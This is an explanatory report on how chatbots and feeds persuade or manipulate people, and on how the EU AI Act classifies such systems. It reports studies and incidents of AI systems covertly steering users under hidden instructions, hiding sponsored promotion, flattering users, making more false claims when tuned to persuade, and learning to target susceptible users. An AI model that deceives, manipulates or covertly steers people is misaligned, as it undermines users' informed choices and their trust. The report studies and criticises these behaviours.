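The same words can be persuasion or manipulation. An assistant that recommends a novel because it suits the reader is persuading. If it recommends the novel because the publisher paid, and conceals this, it is manipulating the reader even if everything it says about the book is true. In experiments on both politics and shopping, manipulation changed fewer minds than open persuasion, so it is not necessarily more effective.

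### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, most of them under instructions to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive setup moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained a month later.

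The researchers then compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Picking the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
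| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

Personalisation, which features in many warnings about AI propaganda, increased persuasion the least. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so a group without much money could build its own persuasive chatbot.

Most of the changes that made the model more persuasive did so by making it state more claims presented as fact. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

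When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. A provider that makes an assistant more persuasive could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

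Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, it still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

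The advantage came from volume, as the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. AI probably would not have the same advantage in a spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver a long reply almost instantly.

Professional canvassers lost too, by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for talking to Claude Opus 4.6.

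People were bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up. The models averaged 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and someone who receives that many can't weigh most of them. This complicates the definition of persuasion, because the models were giving reasons, but perhaps too many for anyone to use in deciding what to believe.

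Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable, nor was the effect of either the AI or the humans on donations.

Advertisements may be a more practical comparison than world champions, whom campaigns rarely hire. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

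### Eight weeks of covert steering

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about a chosen issue. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok showed what influence might look like in ordinary use when it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but they might not notice if a company did this more carefully.

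To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it. For the first four weeks, the assistant did not try to steer anyone. For the next eight, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

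Eight weeks of covert steering shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, covert steering shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21. The 1-point shift by itself is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the reason is that the assistant seldom got a chance. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the steered group never encountered the subject. The instructions increased the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. A simple formula separates this lack of exposure from the weakness of the message:

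average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

If everyone reached had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, which is the share reached (0.51) times the open conversation's effect (0.36). Limited reach cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the message cut it by a further factor of five. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many were also weeks old by the final survey. People who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours moved more, but the researchers did not assign that timing at random.

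People whose usual topics gave the assistant more chances to make the argument heard it 2.4 times as often as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Users who were covertly steered also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it detectably less during the experiment, so covert steering might do little commercial damage.

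Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for steering. Covert steering on abortion or in a presidential race would probably achieve less. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, or quietly change which sources it draws on, and the study tested neither.

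### Intent and exposure

The provider had the same aim in the covert and open conversations, but the effects differed tenfold. Intent is therefore a poor measure of influence, even though the AI Act's election entry depends on intent. How much an assistant sways people depends heavily on what they choose to talk about and for how long.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a week in September. Only about 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues, 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent, or about 25 conversations, asked whom or what to vote for. The share of users who ask for voting advice could be higher than the share of conversations, since someone who talks to Claude every day needs to ask only once.

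Assistants have more opportunity to influence voters around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10 percent of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters often know little about these lower-profile votes, so an assistant's answer may influence them more. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use a chatbot for voting advice in the October 2025 election.

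### Steering what people buy

Shoppers, unlike most voters, often ask for recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20 percent of the time.

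| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine put them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot put them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

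The models praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with success were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them in a few flat words. A shopper is unlikely to notice this lack of enthusiasm.

When warnings and labels disclosed the promotion, the share of people the chatbot steered fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Disclosure may bring manipulation closer to persuasion without protecting people's choices. The chatbot was less effective when it hid its intent, because it had to promote less forcefully, but it still steered far more people than the search engine did.

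It is less clear that the shoppers were worse off. When offered a dollar in place of their book, about a third kept the book, and there was no significant difference between the groups. After they learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that faced persuasion. The books were cheap and popular, so a bad choice would waste little money or time. The experiment does not show whether a chatbot could steer people as easily towards a loan or a pension, where the higher stakes would give them more reason to check.

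Salvi and colleagues point out that companies now experimenting with advertising in chatbots had earlier called it "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay free of advertising.

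If OpenAI keeps that promise, its advertisements should resemble the chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, which had little effect. The danger comes from using the model to persuade users on the advertiser's behalf. Outsiders can't see a provider's instructions, but they could ask an assistant the same questions every week and check whether its answers begin to favour certain products or policies. Velez and colleagues recommend this kind of audit for politics.

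### Wrong answers about voting

An assistant can also affect an election without anyone intending it to. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November 2026 midterms, using questions based on common Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of answers in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

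The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The rate that the average voter faced depends on how many people use each product, so the overall figure does not measure it. For voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of answers were refusals, errors or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that an earlier test had found nearly a third of answers about voting incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may still be correct, so the two results do not conflict.

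*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, covers the nonprofit's test and a second test by NPR. NPR posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, some saying that the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the NPR story.

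Anthropic replied that the nonprofit had done part of its research through Anthropic's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared the answers it got there with the website's and found them similar. Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's instructions on voting advice. OpenAI objected that NPR's test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, Meta pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which runs Grok, did not respond.

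OpenAI's objection is fair for the lists of candidates, since few voters would press a reluctant chatbot that way. It does not apply to the errors about deadlines, which came from ordinary questions and are also easier to fix. OpenAI announced on 20 October in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now used voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials.

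A neutral provider's chatbot can also repeat other people's propaganda. The nonprofit Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages for chatbots to repeat. When its researchers asked about attacks on candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of the sources cited, while the share from partisan outlets and social media rose. In such cases, whoever wrote the page intends to influence votes, but the chatbot's provider may not know about it.

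### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials.

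The result is encouraging because people who hold such beliefs have a reputation for ignoring evidence. Many may never have met anyone with the patience and knowledge to answer their particular points. But in an experiment published in 2026, Costello and colleagues found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Laboratory results on persuasion carry over to ordinary use only if people have the conversation without being paid and the effect lasts until they act. Political persuasion does badly on both conditions, since few people seek out long arguments against their own views and most of the effect fades within months. Correcting conspiracy theories also does badly on the first, because convinced believers have little reason to ask a chatbot for a rebuttal.

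Small effects could still matter in a close race. If one assistant reached a fifth of voters and moved one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.4 percentage points. That is an upper-end guess, because covert steering had little effect on an easier subject.

Findings on shopping probably apply better to ordinary use, because people raise the subject themselves and often buy soon afterwards. Private decisions may be the most exposed to influence. Someone who asks an assistant every night whether to leave their partner gives it the chances to sway them that it lacked on basic income, and any bias in its advice, intended or not, reaches them just before they decide.

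## Why a test of intended use misses these harms, and the case for it

Suppose an assistant's advice helps to end a user's marriage, and nobody at the company intended it. The assistant's risk tier does not change. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk under Annex III. This test can miss harm in five ways:

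- A system's training objective can differ from its declared purpose.
- People can use it for something its provider never declared.
- Harm can build up over many uses that each look harmless.
- Small effects on individuals can add up across a population.
- Foreseeable misuse counts only once a system is already high-risk.

There are also good reasons to keep the test, and moving feeds and chatbots into the high-risk tier would fix less than one might expect.

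### What a system is for and what it learns to do

A provider describes a system's purpose in words but trains the system to optimise a numerical score. A company might describe its feed as a way to find posts people care about, while the ranker maximises a weighted sum of predicted likes and replies. Any harm depends on those weights, which engineers can adjust quickly without changing the product description. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, made the model flatter people, but ChatGPT's intended use as a general assistant did not change.

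The Act's drafters knew about this difference. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives", and recital 12 explains that these may differ from the intended purpose. But the objectives only help to decide whether software counts as an AI system, and they play no part in the Annex III test.

In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Ottawa, Boine (2025) points out that the Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, a feed intended to hold people's attention performs well when it keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning.

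### When people use a system for something else

Kirk's survey found that people who want company or emotional support from AI mostly use general assistants, so providers don't have to declare most of this use.

Boine argues more generally that the area in which people use an AI system is a poor guide to the harm it can do. For example, American lawyers who used ChatGPT to help with their legal briefs cited court cases that it had made up. Annex III covers software intended to help judges research the law, but not software that lawyers use to prepare their arguments.

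The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general chatbot, not its provider, defines the intended purpose, and may take on a provider's duties if the use is high-risk. This seems to conflict with the Act's definition, which refers only to the provider. The approach might still work for a business that adopts a chatbot for hiring, but not for someone who confides in one at home, because the Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal reasons. It would also make little sense to hold lonely people responsible for managing the risks of their own attachment.

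A company can also choose to build the product that comes with fewer duties. Boine quotes a 2023 interview in which Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, explained why he chose to make AI companions. He said an AI doctor would take much longer to launch because it must not give people false information, but "friends you can do really fast". He was speaking about regulatory burdens in general, before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the remark is not evidence of the Act's effects. But a founder who chose companions over an AI doctor today would have fewer duties under the Act.

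### Harm that builds up and adds up

Most systems on Annex III help someone make a decision about another person, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Boine thinks lawmakers had recent scandals in mind, including those over Amazon's CV-screening tool and COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. In these cases the harm happens at a particular moment, whereas no single moment harms a person who scrolls for three hours a night. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of a single post damaging someone's mental health is tiny, but the chance of such damage is much higher over a year of posts and across all the platform's users.

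Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, argues that the main risks of recommender systems are collective, whereas the high-risk rules suit systems that make decisions about individuals. How much this matters depends on the numbers. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them and add up the results for every possible harm:

expected harm = sum of (probability of each harm × its severity)

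The figures below are invented and include only one type of harm per system. Severity is counted in bad days, which are days of unnecessary unemployment for the hiring tool and days spoiled by poor sleep or low mood for the feed.

| | Hiring tool | Video feed |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in a year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Uses per person in a year | 1 application | 36,500 posts |
| Share of people harmed | 2% | 1% |
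| Bad days for each person harmed | 30 | 10 |
| Expected harm per use | 14.4 hours | 0.24 seconds |
| Expected harm per person | 0.6 days | 0.1 days |
| Total harm in a year | 600,000 days | 10 million days |

The hiring tool is about 219,000 times as harmful as the feed per use and six times as harmful per person. But the feed does about 17 times as much harm in total, and its total would still be larger if it harmed only 0.1 percent of its users. The two systems would do equal harm at 0.06 percent. Nobody knows the true share for any real feed, but the ranking of the two systems depends on whether a regulator measures harm per use, per person or in total.

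The bottom row is not necessarily the right one. It leaves out the pleasure and information that the other 99 million people get from the feed. Someone could also reasonably deny that many people's bad nights add up to something worse than a smaller number of lost jobs. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act in effect considers severity first and probability second, because Annex III lists uses that can seriously affect someone's rights. On that approach, the hiring tool belongs in the higher tier whatever the totals, and a regulator may never count how often a mild harm occurs.

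However, considering severity first does not fully justify the present tiers. No harm is more severe than death, and a coroner found that online content, some of it selected by algorithms, contributed to Molly Russell's death.

### Misuse that counts too late

Under Article 9, only providers of high-risk systems must evaluate foreseeable misuse. A provider in a lower tier may therefore never look for such misuse or produce the evidence that would justify a higher tier. OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, but the high-risk rules did not require it to, and another company could decide not to check.

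Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever measurement method gives the lowest risk. A provider that counts only harms it has already observed, and collects very little data, can report a probability of zero. This is a problem wherever the Act relies on providers to assess their own systems.

To solve the problem, lawmakers would have to change the list of high-risk uses as well as broaden the meaning of "intended purpose". If the law treated every foreseeable use as intended, confiding in a chatbot would be one of ChatGPT's purposes. But that would not make ChatGPT high-risk, because emotional support is not on the list.

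### The case for classifying by purpose

The same product can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. Boine gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain the ground. Manufacturers have to meet one European standard for fabric used in roads and a different one for fabric used in dams. Basing standards on intended use lets regulators set requirements before a dam fails, without wastefully holding every roll to the requirements for dams.

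AI providers also need to know their duties before they release a system. The European Commission stresses that a high-risk system must comply from the moment it goes on the market. At that point it may have no users, so there are no effects to measure, but there is already a description of what it is for. An inspector can read an advertisement and a manual in an afternoon, whereas Gauthier's team needed seven weeks to estimate a few political effects of one feed.

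A test based on effects could protect people less. Under an intended-use test, job applicants will be entitled to safeguards against CV-scoring software without first proving that it has treated anyone unfairly. If the law required proof of harm, companies could dispute the evidence for years, as they have over teenagers' mental health, where independent researchers also disagree. Authorities in different countries might also interpret the same studies differently, whereas the Commission says classification under Annex III has the same effect in every member state.

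Regulators also have limited time and staff. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the minimal tier as a "broad safe harbour" that lets authorities save their resources for serious risks.

Putting too many systems in the high-risk tier would also be expensive. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. As Nannini notes, large companies can absorb such costs more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect the companies that already dominate a market. Strict rules may also discourage useful personalisation. For example, a learning platform that avoids profiling its pupils might not detect that one of them is struggling with mathematics.

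Finally, lawmakers did not intend the AI Act to deal with every harm that involves AI. On election interference, the Commission says the Act "addresses a different layer" from the laws on platforms and political advertising, because it covers the safety of systems that people use legitimately. It adds that AI on very large platforms must also comply with the risk-management duties in the Digital Services Act. Boine, a critic of the AI Act, thinks consumer law offers the most useful tools against manipulative companion apps, provided authorities enforce it.

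The argument from certainty is very strong on the day a system is released, but much weaker for a feed that has run for ten years and whose provider has more data about human behaviour than any university. The arguments about staff and cost are good reasons not to regulate thousands of small systems, but the EU has designated only about two dozen platforms and search engines as very large, and their owners can afford lawyers and auditors. Teichmann's examples of minimal-risk AI include video games and business analytics, which suggests he was not mainly defending the treatment of the largest feeds. The appeal to other laws is the hardest to answer from the AI Act alone, because its strength depends on how well those laws work.

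### Which high-risk duties would have caught these harms

The simplest remedy would be to call feeds and chatbots high-risk. Four of the resulting duties seem most relevant:

- Risk management (Article 9) requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.
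- Data governance (Article 10) requires suitable, representative data and a search for biases that could affect people's safety or rights.
- Human oversight (Article 14) requires a design that lets people understand the system's output, override it and stop the system.
- Post-market monitoring (Article 72) requires the provider to collect and analyse data about the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

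The table gives estimates of whether each duty would have caught the documented or alleged harms if the provider had carried it out competently and in good faith.

| Harm | Risk management | Data governance | Human oversight | Post-market monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds that promote hostile political posts | Perhaps, if the provider treats hostility as a risk to rights | No | No | Only with experiments |
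| Compulsive scrolling | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it measures unwanted use |
| Self-harm posts shown to vulnerable teenagers | Yes | Unlikely | Partly, if staff review flagged accounts | Yes |
| Flattery by chatbots | Yes, with suitable tests | Partly, by checking whether raters favour agreement | No | Partly, since user ratings can hide it |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | No | No | Only if it follows users for months |
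| Suicide or delusion after long conversations | Yes, with tests of long conversations | No | Partly, if staff can step in | Yes |
| Covert steering towards a sponsor's products | Unlikely, if the provider wants the steering | No | No | Unlikely |
| Wrong answers about voting | Yes | Partly, by finding outdated material | No | Yes |

Risk management works best here because it is a general duty to look for risks. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a serious risk assessment would probably have led to one. However, finding a risk does not settle what the provider must do about it. The Act accepts that some risk will remain, and Teichmann notes that it sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. It also sets no limit for lost sleep. For most uses on Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. A company that earns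 money from viewing time would therefore be the first to judge how much compulsive viewing is acceptable.

Data governance rules do the least to prevent these harms. Boine listed harms from general-purpose AI, including emotional reliance, harmful advice and lost skills, and considered whether very strong data rules would be enough to prevent each one. She answered "no" for every harm except bias, for which she answered "unlikely". Data rules might still help a little with flattery, because raters' preference for agreement is a bias in the training data that a provider could look for and correct before training the model.

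Another high-risk duty, in Article 15, fits feeds better than the rules on data do. It requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops such as the one in feed ranking. It could weaken that loop but would not remove autoplay or notifications in the middle of the night.

Human oversight makes sense in a recruitment office, where someone can look at a ranking and overrule it. A feed makes far too many choices for anyone to review, and the only person present is the user, who may be unable to stop. Oversight is more realistic for the rare conversations that suggest danger. Suppose software flags 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week for signs of suicidal planning, and a trained person spends ten minutes on each. That would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. Facebook has at times relied on about 15,000 content moderators, so a staff of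 that size is plausible. The larger objection is that strangers would be reading some of the most private things people write.

Post-market monitoring depends on what the provider decides to measure. The Act defines performance by a system's intended purpose, so a provider could monitor whether its feed holds attention and report excellent results. But the provider's risk management must also take account of new risks that monitoring reveals.

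High-risk status would also bring a fifth duty, which could matter more than the other four. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths and serious harm to health that a system directly or indirectly led to. They must report once they establish a link or a reasonable likelihood of one, with a limit of 10 days for a death and generally 15 days for other incidents. The Commission's recent review of the Act's lists had to rely on a database built mostly from news stories. Compulsory reports would give officials better evidence, though a company that fears lawsuits might be slow to conclude that a link is likely.

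High-risk status would therefore help most with severe harms to identifiable people. It would do less about slow harms, unless providers chose to look for them, and very little about small shifts in opinion. It would not have prevented any of the cases now in court, because the duties for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027.

### Chatbots that become high-risk because of hiring

Some general chatbots may be classed as high-risk without any change to the list, because the Commission's draft guidelines cover systems that providers market broadly without consistently excluding uses such as hiring. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly. This might also seem to protect people who become attached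 to these chatbots.

Whether the duties cover dependence turns on what the provider has to assess. Article 9 refers to risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose. If a chatbot is intended for almost any use, its purpose arguably includes late-night conversations about loneliness, and the provider would have to consider dependence. A provider would probably answer that the duties apply because of hiring and should focus on it. It could point out that Article 9 requires testing against metrics suited to the intended purpose, and that the Act is supposed to be proportionate.

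If the provider's answer prevailed, its risk assessment would cover whether the chatbot ranks men above equally qualified women. The data checks would cover CVs, a recruiter would provide the human oversight, and monitoring would track who got interviews. The chatbot could pass every test and still encourage a user's delusions. Incident reporting might be an exception, because the definition of a serious incident refers to harm the system causes without mentioning the use that made it high-risk. A suicide linked to such a chatbot could therefore be reportable, even though it had nothing to do with hiring.

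A provider could also easily remove this protection by consistently ruling out hiring and the other listed uses, which would take its system out of the high-risk tier.

### Other ways to sort systems

Nannini proposes that courts judge how much influence a system really has. His "graduated influence" test has four factors:

- decisional weight, or how far a recommendation determines the outcome
- reversibility, or how easily people can undo the result
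- transparency, or whether people can understand and correct the system's picture of their preferences
- user agency, or whether people can adjust, ignore or replace the recommendations

A system that does badly on several factors would presumably be high-risk, though a strong result on one factor could make up for a weak result on another, and the importance of each factor could vary by field. Nannini applies the test to two examples. Software that recommends university courses might move out of the high-risk tier, because students can read the full catalogue, talk to advisers and change courses later. Software that filters job applications before anyone reads them would stay in that tier, because applicants cannot override the filter or recover a lost opportunity.

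The test faces a serious legal obstacle. Nannini offers it as a way of interpreting the exceptions in Article 6(3), and a court would have to read the profiling clause very loosely to exempt a course recommender that profiles people. The test could also only lower the tier of systems already listed as high-risk, so it could not move a feed into a higher one.

Even if lawmakers applied the four factors to every system, a feed might still count as low-risk. Each video has little decisional weight, and a viewer can skip it in a second. Nannini rates music recommendations as low-risk for much the same reason. But people who switched on X's algorithm followed new accounts that kept shaping what they saw, and nobody can recover a year of lost sleep. The test would capture these harms only if courts assessed months of recommendations together.

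In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Claudio Novelli and colleagues propose assessing realistic scenarios instead of broad fields of use. Their method borrows from research on climate risk, where the danger from a flood depends on the hazard, who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how well the authorities respond. For a chatbot, it would distinguish an adult who drafts a business letter from a depressed 14-year-old who talks to the same system for four hours a night. The hazard is similar, but the 14-year-old is much more exposed and vulnerable. The method also weighs the harm against the benefits and the burden of regulation.

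This method comes much closer to how the documented harms arise. But the same chatbot takes part in both scenarios, so the law has to either put it in one tier or give it different duties for different users. If regulators classify chatbots by their worst scenario, nearly every general chatbot will be high-risk. If they average across users, the boy's case will be outweighed by millions of business letters. The method also needs detailed information about who uses a system and how, most of which only the provider has.

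As a partial answer, Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring risk estimates under several definitions of probability. A feed's provider would then report the harm per post, per user and across all users, so it could not report only the most flattering figure. A regulator would still have to decide which figure matters most, but would do so openly.

According to Nannini, the legal scholar Martin Ebers and colleagues think interpretation and official guidance could do much to make the Act more risk-based without amending it. That may work for systems listed in Annex III that pose little danger, but it cannot add a use missing from the list, because the European Commission regards the list as exhaustive.

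Lawmakers could keep the intended-purpose test at launch and add a second review once a system becomes very popular. Providers would have certainty at the start, and regulators would examine only a few services, using evidence that did not exist at launch. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU would be an obvious starting point. But a threshold based on size alone would leave out a companion app with two million users, even if a large share of them were children who talked to it every night.

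## The manipulation ban, platform duties and model duties

EU law still applies to feeds and chatbots that match no entry in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The AI Act bans harmful manipulation by any AI system. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services according to their size, and a separate part of the AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models. All of these rules are already in force.

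### What the manipulation ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions. A case must meet all of them, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
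2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority has to show that the system exploits the vulnerability, but not that it uses a manipulative technique or impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision. The other conditions are much the same as in Article 5(1)(a).

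The European Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than the word suggests, so that it covers manipulative techniques a system learns from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. Something similar happened in Williams's experiment, where a model trained on simulated feedback learned to single out susceptible users. The ban does not apply to incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

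The Commission also distinguishes a manipulative objective from a system's intended purpose, since a provider is unlikely to describe manipulation in its manual. A harmful effect is enough for the ban to apply, even without such an objective. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot meant to encourage healthy living pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect people to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and did not take suitable precautions.

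This part of the Act therefore avoids the main weakness of the Annex III test. It applies to both general and specialised chatbots, even if the provider describes the product as harmless.

However, the ban is difficult to use. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not define "significant harm". In its guidelines, which do not bind courts, the Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

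### A feed and a pleading companion under the ban

The table covers two systems, a feed that ranks posts for engagement and an AI companion that pleads with users when they say goodbye. The assessment of each is tentative because the outcome would depend on the facts of the case.

| Condition | Engagement feed | Pleading companion |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique, or exploited vulnerability | Doubtful for adults, more likely for children | Likely |
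| Objective or effect | Longer use is often an objective | Longer use is at least an effect |
| Material distortion | Arguable | Weak for one conversation, stronger for lasting dependence |
| Significant harm | Hard to show for the average adult, more plausible for vulnerable teenagers | Plausible only in serious cases |

The first difficulty in applying the ban to the feed is deciding whether its technique is prohibited. The European Commission treats personalised recommendations as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can control it. It is stricter about children, and its examples of exploitation include a game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play and systems that use similar rewards to keep young users dependent. But it accepts that companies may legitimately pursue engagement if they respect children's autonomy and safety. An ordinary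 video feed falls somewhere between the practices the Commission accepts and those it calls exploitation.

There is fairly good evidence that feeds distort behaviour in an everyday sense, since most people in Allcott's experiment chose to limit their own use. It is less clear that feeds impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since someone can know how late it is and still keep scrolling. One of the Act's recitals addresses this problem by covering people who notice an influence but cannot resist it.

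Proving harm is probably the biggest obstacle. The average effects of social media on mental health are small, and autoplay and notifications need not involve AI, so an authority would have to link enough of the harm to the ranker. It might have a stronger case if it focused on teenagers whose feeds repeatedly showed them self-harm posts. The Commission normally looks at the average member of the affected group, but would allow authorities to examine effects on particular people when the manipulation is personalised.

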